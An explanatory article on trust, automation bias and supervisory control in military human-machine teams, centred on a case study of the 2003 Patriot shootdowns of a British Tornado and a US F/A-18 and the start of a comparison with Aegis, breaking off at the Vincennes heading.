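# Trust between soldiers and machines, and the untested assumptions about people in military human-machine teams

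## Basic ideas: trust, reliance and the human model

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and an automated or autonomous system that depend on each other to do a task. Examples include a missile crew and the computer that sorts its radar contacts into friend and enemy, a fighter pilot and the drones that fly as wingmen, and a bomb-disposal soldier and a robot. An automated system carries out fixed steps that its users can foresee, while an autonomous one has some freedom to choose its actions. The boundary is blurry and can shift. Mayer (2023) observes in *Trusting machine intelligence* that people come to see an autonomous function as plain automation once they are comfortable with it.

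Militaries want these teams to act faster, strike more precisely, endure longer and operate where people have little chance of controlling a system directly, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force's research laboratory. They also want to keep soldiers out of danger. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate by the research institute RAND that a supply convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37% fewer of them at risk. It also describes Skyborg, a US Air Force programme for drones that would carry sensors ahead of crewed fighters and be cheap enough for a commander to risk losing some.

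The word "team" has critics, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers terms like "supertool" because "teammate" raises expectations that designers may not be able to meet. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the 2022 study, keeps the word because the members of a team depend on each other, whereas a soldier and a map do not. It adds that being on a team does not give a machine equal authority. The committee qualifies the common belief that a team will do better than a person or a machine alone, judging that this holds only if the people can understand and predict the machine, trust it appropriately, decide well with its input and control it in time. Testing the machine alone does not measure any of these abilities.

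### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Military writers often borrow this definition. Someone who has time to check every answer, or who loses nothing when the machine fails, has little need for trust.

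Reliance is whether the person then accepts, checks or overrides the machine's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A person may also rely on a machine without trusting it. In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) give the example of a soldier who might always send the robot to the bomb because the job is so risky.

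So a count of how often people follow a machine is a shaky measure of how much they trust it. Researchers use it anyway. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies tend to measure well-founded trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two are different ideas, and *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) openly takes reliance as a stand-in because no definitive measure of the inner attitude exists. (Questionnaires ask about the attitude directly, with troubles of their own.)

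In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as relying on it too little. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever work remains.

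One route to misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when contrary evidence is available. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996 for people who let an automated cue replace their own search for information. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes two experiments in which students relied on a computer aid too much in one and too little in the other. The students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one experiment they saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and they leaned towards misuse whether the aid was 60%,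 75% or 90% accurate. In the other experiment they saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, and at the end chose whether its answers or theirs would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

One experiment scored the answer to each picture and the other scored a single choice at the end, so the order of events may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, the task and the kind of participant were much the same, and a designer who had run only one of the experiments would have misunderstood how people treat such an aid.

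### Calibration, resolution and where trust comes from

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's actual capability. People who trust a machine more than its capability warrants (overtrust) tend to misuse it, and too little trust (distrust) tends to lead to disuse. Ososky and colleagues argue that designers should calibrate trust rather than maximise it.

Trust resolution is how closely a person's trust in a machine follows changes in its capability from one situation to another. When resolution is poor, trust hardly falls even when capability drops sharply. Lee and See add the related idea of specificity. With high specificity, a person may trust one mode of a system and not another, or trust it less as soon as conditions change. Some authors use "calibration" for all of these ideas.

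Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). People also form a view of a machine before they use it, based on its reputation, gossip and the standing of the people who vouch for it. In an army, those people are instructors and commanders.

A machine's performance record can mislead users when it is all they have to go on. People often expect a machine to work perfectly, and when it errs, Mayer writes, they tend to go straight from overtrust to distrust. In one experiment that Ososky and colleagues discuss, people whose diagnostic aid dropped from 100% to 80% reliability partway through rated it lower than people whose aid had been 80% reliable all along. Warning users about errors in advance helps. Ososky and colleagues conclude that a robot can be imperfect as long as its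 users can understand and predict its failures. A 
performance record also gives only an average, which doesn't show where the machine is likely to fail. Users need some understanding of how the machine works to judge that.

### An invented example: 100 radar tracks

Suppose a computer classifies 100 radar tracks as friendly or hostile. In this invented example, the computer is right 99% of the time on the 77 easy tracks and 60% of the time on the 23 ambiguous ones, or about 90% overall. The crew's own judgement is right 80% of the time on both kinds. "Overruling" below means that the crew goes by its own judgement on a track.

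| What the crew does | Errors on easy tracks | Errors on ambiguous tracks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Ignores the machine | 15.4 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Overrules on the 23 ambiguous tracks | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overrules on 23 tracks picked at random | 4.1 | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| Overrules on 23 easy tracks | 5.1 | 9.2 | 14.3 |

The last three crews each rely on the machine for 77 tracks in 100, but their errors range from about 5 to about 14 because some crews know better than others when to trust it. A survey of average trust, or a count of how often each crew went along with the computer, could easily miss this difference.

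*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same point about AI advice in high-stakes work, where users have to recognise when the advice is more or less reliable and adapt. An older study that Lee and See cite offers odd support for this. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

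Sometimes the right correction is more trust. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) compared how real workers used answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a simulated rule for calibrated trust. When worker and model disagreed, the workers followed the model 70% of the time and the rule about 92%. The rule would have raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to the model's own 88.4%. The paper recommends raising trust in the cases where the AI is strong and leaving the rest alone. (The team with calibrated trust still did slightly worse than the model alone, so a human partner is no automatic gain.)

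The radar example assumes that the crew can tell ambiguous tracks from easy ones in time, and that it judges 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly. A crew that was right only half the time on ambiguous tracks would make about 12 errors by overruling the computer on them, and would do better to accept the computer's answer every time. The best procedure therefore depends on the crew's accuracy, which can't be measured by testing the computer.

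### The human model

That 80% is a small example of a human model, which is what a machine's designers assume, in code or only in their heads, about how its users will behave. Some human models are explicit, such as a simulated partner that stands in for a pilot while engineers train a drone, or a reaction-time figure in a specification. Others are implicit and never written down. The most common of these is probably the assumption that the operator will catch errors.

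Another implicit assumption is that a better machine makes a better team. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 mathematical analysis of monitoring tasks by Robert Sorkin and David Woods that contradicts it. In that analysis, the threshold at which an alarm performed best by itself was not the best one for the alarm and its operator together.

Designs need human models because joint work depends on predictability, which is how well one partner's actions match what the other expects. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists mutual predictability as a basic requirement of any joint activity, since people can't plan their own part without a fair idea of what the others will do. The machine must therefore be able to predict the person, too. A drone can keep station on a crewed fighter only if its software has a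 good estimate of where the pilot will turn. Human partners also correct their models of each other as they work, whereas nobody makes such checks on a designer's assumption once it is in the software. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, a brigade commander was unsure whether a staff member had noticed a change on the shared display, and called to make sure.

People also change their behaviour once they have the machine. They take more risks with technology they believe to be safe, which is called behavioural adaptation. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) reviews research which found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that such risk-taking had cancelled out the benefit of car safety measures, a conclusion that later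 work softened. Even a smaller effect is a problem for designers, because people measured before they have used a system will soon behave differently. Making the machine adapt to its user may not help. Klein and colleagues warn that this can make the machine less predictable, and its operators more reluctant to adapt in turn.

### Supervisory control and the problem of monitoring

The assumption that the operator will catch errors matters most under supervisory control, where the machine acts and the person watches, sets goals and intervenes. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two military versions. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after an operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless an operator vetoes the action within a set time, so a confused or slow operator has the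 same effect as one who agrees. The Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, offers both modes.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what can go wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, including watching for failures in the automation. Vigilance experiments since 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing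 what they are.

Taking over from an automated system is as hard as noticing a fault in it. Manual skill fades without use, and the operator has to step in just when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Plant operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the supervisor also can't check in real time that its decisions are correct, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

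The half-hour limit may not apply directly to a missile crew in crowded airspace, because their screens are busy. But they can have too much to track instead. Cummings and colleagues report that in simulations of operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The National Academies study extends Bainbridge's concerns to AI, and adds that when an automated recommendation is wrong, the people overseeing it become more likely to make the same mistake. This makes the operator a much weaker safeguard than an independent second opinion would be.

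### What validation would take

Validating a human model means checking it against the behaviour of real people who resemble the intended users, doing the real task or a close copy of it. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did, so a result from a campus laboratory may not apply to a cockpit. The setting also matters. Mayer cites a warning from the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks that trust formed in low-risk basic training may differ from trust formed in exercises that simulate a battlefield.

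To test the assumption that "the operator will catch errors", testers would have to let the machine be wrong and count how often crews notice in time. Even if crews caught thirty errors out of thirty, by the usual 95% standard they could still be missing nearly one error in ten. A machine that is wrong on one track in ten produces thirty errors in about 300 tracks, but one that is wrong on one track in a thousand needs about 30,000, so better machines take longer to test. Testers can save time by planting more errors, but crews then learn to expect them, and catching expected errors is a different and easier job than spotting the first one after weeks of correct answers. Bainbridge saw a related problem, that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were raised to keep them alert.

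People adapt and their skills fade, so one trial before fielding also cannot show how the same crews will perform a year later. Such checks compete for money and time with work on the machine, which has tended to take priority. When Konaev and colleagues surveyed US military research on autonomy and AI in 2021, they found few programmes that studied trust in human-machine teams directly. Most of the effort went into building trustworthy features into the system.

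## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews engaged eleven targets with it. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died. The case is well documented, largely because an Army general asked Army psychologists how the crews had come to trust the system so completely.

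John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, produced much of that record. He began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and had warned about its automation eleven years before the shootdowns, so he is very well informed but not quite neutral.

### How Patriot classifies a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it normally gives permission to fire.

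When Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal). It uses the way the object flies and other cues, including whether the object answers an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The crew then adds what it knows from outside the system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

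These are management by consent and management by exception, the two forms of supervisory control described earlier. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) classes the switch to automatic as "trading" control with the computer rather than sharing it. Hawley mainly objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving an operator few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

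An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which was in service briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer controlled the engagement. Hawley considers this reasonable for Safeguard, since commanders in a nuclear war would accept a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles share the sky and the computer has many more chances to mistake one for another.

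When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. Studies that Hawley had worked on suggested that the mode's logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and some Cold War scenarios might call for it.

Upgrades starting in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Such engagements are too fast and intricate for a person to control step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Critics later disputed how many Scuds they had stopped, but the Army left the war convinced that Patriot worked. It already had some reason for doubt. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Department of Defense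 acknowledged in *False Alarms and False Targets* that Patriots had fired at false targets during the war.

In 1992 Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, which applied the existing research on automation to air defence, and urged developers and trainers to be careful with the automatic mode. By his account, he did not persuade them. The Army later reduced both crews' training and their level of experience.

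### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account of its shootdown.

The Tornado's pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The crew fired, and its missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

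The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which lay outside the control van. Programmers had given the computer very broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. A crew could follow a procedure for a failed IFF, but only if they knew it had failed.

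The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board judged that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

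Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while the RAF board put the time at about one minute. They may have measured from different moments. The difference matters because the board also found that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was a realistic option if the crew had a minute, but hardly possible in under ten seconds. Either way, Patriot training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

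US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, so the accident did not depend on anyone breaking them.

### The F/A-18

Two days later, an F-16 pilot who had been warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, false ballistic missiles kept appearing on the displays of a battery where the television reporter Robert Riggs was embedded, and the operators wondered which ones were real. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

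After the loss of the Tornado, units had improvised a safeguard. They left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each engagement.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Hawley's 2017 account, no such missile existed, and investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting kept them from firing. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches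 on its own radar seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to White's F/A-18.

Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The safeguard had changed what "ready" meant, and it worked only if everyone in the chain remembered the change. That assumption about people was improvised in the field within days and was no better tested than the one it was meant to correct.

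Other accounts of the second shootdown differ. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command post ordered two missiles launched. In 2019 the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy, concluded that the operator had approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently examining the available information, according to Kelsey Atherton's *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, published by Brookings.

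In Central Command's version and the Center's, somebody decided to shoot and was wrong about the target. This is an example of automation bias, and a more sceptical operator might have prevented it. In Hawley's version, nobody decided to shoot. Scepticism about the track would still have helped, but the immediate error was about what state the machine was in, and a clearer display or a different switch might have helped more. In all three accounts, people accepted a false missile track. The agreement between batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because if interference caused the false track, two radars affected by it at once were hardly independent sources.

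An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Eleven engagements and 41,000 sorties

Two of the eleven US engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, instead compared the two losses with all coalition flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, so there was one fatal mistake for every 20,000 or so sorties. These aircraft flew under the radars of some 60 Patriot batteries, which may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

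Both figures are correct. Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, so friendly sorties outnumbered them by more than 4,000 to one. With so few engagements, even a very rare error was bound to make up a large share of them. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had shot down the same two aircraft, about 0.2% of engagements would have been mistakes. The Board noted that a largely automatic protocol, with operators who trusted the software, was designed for heavy missile attack and poorly suited to the war that took place.

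The ratio also affects how much the crews should have trusted the system. A crew that saw a missile symbol needed to know how often such symbols were correct, which depends on the number of real missiles in the sky as well as the quality of the software. Crews had reason to trust the same software more during a missile barrage than on a quiet night when many aircraft were returning to base. They needed to adjust their trust to these changes in reliability, an ability called trust resolution, but their training gave them little basis for doing so.

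### The Army's search for a cause

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, emailed the Army Research Laboratory to ask how to get vigilance at the right moment from people whose job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than have the two nights reconstructed again. For the laboratory's inquiry, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project, Hawley and colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the boards' files, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

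Hawley's 2007 report traces the problem to design. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew, which Parasuraman and Riley would call abuse of automation and Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Designers and testers paid little attention to what the leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train operators, or how reliable the decisions of crew and computer together would be. Over some 25 years of upgrades, the crew's role then shifted from operating a weapon to supervising one. Because no single upgrade made the change, training and test methods never caught up with it.

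Meanwhile, a series of operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this in later software, and looked for technical remedies such as more artificial intelligence. Crew training and battle procedures did not cover the problem. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

The apparent success of 1991 strengthened that belief, and Patriot units developed a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In the terms of the previous section, their trust rested on performance, but at a different task. Success in hitting Scuds is little evidence that a computer can distinguish a Tornado jet from missiles.

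Training did not correct the belief. Instructors taught air battles as a routine to master, much like setting up the equipment, and units judged crews ready for combat when they performed the drills well. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced soldiers to key positions in the control van and at the battalion command post.

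This explanation is plausible, and other inquiries support parts of it. The RAF board described Patriot training in almost the same words, although it had shared information with the US investigators and so was not a fully independent source. The Defense Science Board also criticised the reliance on automatic operation. But the project was a retrospective case study led by someone whose earlier warnings its findings supported, and it had no comparison group of better-trained crews in the same situation, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. The Defense Science Board listed IFF first among the shortfalls and weak links between air defence systems second. It noted that the encrypted IFF mode had already performed badly in many exercises. Even a superbly trained crew with no link to headquarters and no IFF reply from the Tornado might have shot it down.

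### The assumption that nobody tested

Hawley's central finding, set out in the 2007 report, is that Patriot's developers knew the hardware and software were unreliable at classifying tracks but assumed that operators could compensate. No one ever tested this assumption, and the events of 2003 indicated that it was unwarranted.

Invented figures show how much the system's accuracy depended on the crew catching the computer's errors. Suppose the computer misclassifies 100 of every 1,000 tracks. If the crew catches 90% of those errors, 10 tracks remain misclassified, or 1% of the total. If it catches 20%, 80 remain, or 8%. A test of the computer alone would give the same score in both cases.

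| Computer's error rate | Errors the crew catches | Correct answers the crew wrongly overrules | Wrong tracks left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | none | 10 |
| 10% | 20% | none | 80 |
| 5% | 20% | none | 40 |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 55 |

Halving the computer's error rate does not make up for a weak crew. If the crew catches only 20% of errors, engineers would have to cut the computer's error rate from 10% to 1.25% to match the strong crew with the original computer. The last row also counts correct answers that the crew overrules. A crew that catches most errors but overrules one correct answer in twenty creates 45 new errors, and if it overruled more than one in ten, the team would do worse than the computer alone. In air defence, some of those new errors would be failures to shoot at real missiles.

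The same crew's catch rate also varies with how much time they have, what their displays show and whether they can reach headquarters. A rate measured in a well-connected battery on a training range would probably have been too high for the battery that shot down the Tornado.

The Army had a programme for examining the human side of its equipment, called MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), which dated from the mid-1980s. When an official asked how 20 years of this work on Patriot had missed the problems, Hawley's team reviewed the assessments and test reports. They found a great deal about controls, display symbols and users' opinions, but no discussion of whether operators could supervise the automation effectively. Human performance problems had begun to appear in earlier test results, but assessors tended to treat them as isolated training issues to be fixed later, and mostly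 nobody fixed them. The team also found no mention of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident or the *Vincennes*, the Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although the literature on human error had discussed both at length.

The assessments relied heavily on questionnaires, and Hawley doubts that these can reveal such a weakness. Operators who are new to a system often don't know what they are missing. A crew that believes Patriot never confuses aircraft with missiles will sincerely report that it can supervise Patriot well.

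### The 2006 test

The Army wrote a new software package, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to fix many of the faults revealed in Iraq. It also added a fire coordination centre at the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should run engagements. Hawley's team evaluated human performance in the 2006 operational test.

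Before the test, soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003 were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. Test planners rewrote events to avoid tasks the crews could not do.

A test with poorly prepared crews can't separate bad software from bad training, so Hawley worried that this one would be "hollow", the US Government Accountability Office's term for a test that is carried out but teaches little. The test was therefore a poor measure of how well PDB-6 could perform with expert operators. It was more useful as evidence about the human model, because soldiers with ordinary Army training would have to catch the errors. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the current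 training standard provided.

Hawley's team then met what he calls enormous pressure to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes. The request for release mostly left out the human performance problems. Part of the reason was bureaucratic. A programme manager whose hardware fails a test must produce a plan to correct it, and the evaluator tracks that plan. When training fell short, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible for it, and they did not have to respond. (Reform of the testing rules is a later subject.)

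### What changed and what did not

The quickest change was to take firing decisions away from the crews. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask first, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

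Engineers later replaced the standby workaround with a dedicated control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, and crews no longer have to remember a second meaning for "ready". In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes it as a step back from full automation. In his 2017 paper, he adds that the Army changed the chain of command to give engagement decisions more oversight, and that trainees now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. The most important change, in his view, is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong.

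A later Army manual, which Atherton quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. They may engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in either mode, and typically use automatic. This rule prevents automatic fire on targets the computer has classified as aircraft, but it would not by itself have prevented either shootdown in 2003, because the computer had classified both aircraft as missiles. Preventing such errors requires better classification, the use of Weapon Safe, or a person who doubts the computer's label.

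Training changed less. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school ran a demonstration of deliberate practice, in which expert instructors take trainees through hard cases, with soldiers from an operational unit. The results were positive. Units can now acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most. After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, again found that the system required more expertise than Army training provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on before they were truly proficient, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

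### The case for automation

Hawley still did not oppose automatic engagement. In a saturation attack, many ballistic missiles arrive at once and could overwhelm people who have to approve each shot. He also warns of crews that trust the automation too little and restrict it when it should act on its own. He and colleagues had argued in 2005 that air defence needs automation because missiles now approach so fast. He criticises the Army for carrying over a mode suited to one kind of war without asking how Patriot's circumstances differed.

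The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Board counted eight certain successes and one probable, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It granted that the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, though their short range made them harder to stop. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. That figure is a guess about what nine missiles would have hit, but any fair account of the three deaths also has to consider the lives Patriot may have saved.

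The dispute is therefore about how much control a person can have before the defence becomes too slow. The Board wanted more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought operators could take a larger part in the decision without slowing it much. After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley had come to doubt that people can reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he was no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. In his view, an inadequately trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, even if the rules require human control. Measuring how many errors crews catch, and how many seconds this takes, would help settle the dispute.

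The question has become more pressing. In 2005 the Board predicted that later wars would use Patriot for missile defence and air defence at the same time. In the summer of 2026 US Army air defenders were in the largest air and missile defence fight in the country's history, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*. The Pentagon plans to triple production of Patriot missiles (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*).

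The Army also plans to merge two Patriot specialties into a single job from October 2026, according to Terrill (2026) in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*. The job would cover the operation and maintenance of both Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts missiles at higher altitudes. Soldiers who know how the equipment works, as Hawley wanted operators to, may be better at judging when to doubt it. But repairs and a second system would take time away from practising air battles. The announcement gives no indication that the Army has measured either effect.

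Friendly fire still brings down aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the war with Iran, but does not link the losses to Patriot in particular. In December, after one American aircraft brought down another, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

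## Two shootdowns by Aegis warships, 1988 and 2024

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a ship's radar, identification equipment, missiles, and data links with other ships and aircraft. The crew runs it from the ship's combat information centre. Aegis does much the same job as Patriot, but its two best-known friendly-fire or mistaken-identity shootdowns did not start with the computer mislabelling an aircraft and the crew accepting the label.

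### What Aegis does and what its crew decides

Crews control how much Aegis does by itself by switching on "doctrines", which are sets of rules for the computer to follow. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare the main settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
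|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows radar tracks | Labels each track friend, unknown or hostile, and decides whether to fire |
| IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Queries aircraft electronically, labels tracks and removes clutter | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Fires the missile |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

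Auto SM is management by consent and Auto-Special is management by exception, so the Aegis modes offer nearly the same choices as Patriot's, but the Navy staffs the system differently. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

One of their main cues is the reply to an IFF query. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is harder to interpret, because the aircraft may be hostile, its transponder may have failed, as the Tornado's did, or the ship's own equipment may be broken. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns sailors about this and advises them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Even a crew that had learned to doubt its IFF would then treat a fault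 in its own ship's equipment as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

### The Vincennes, 1988

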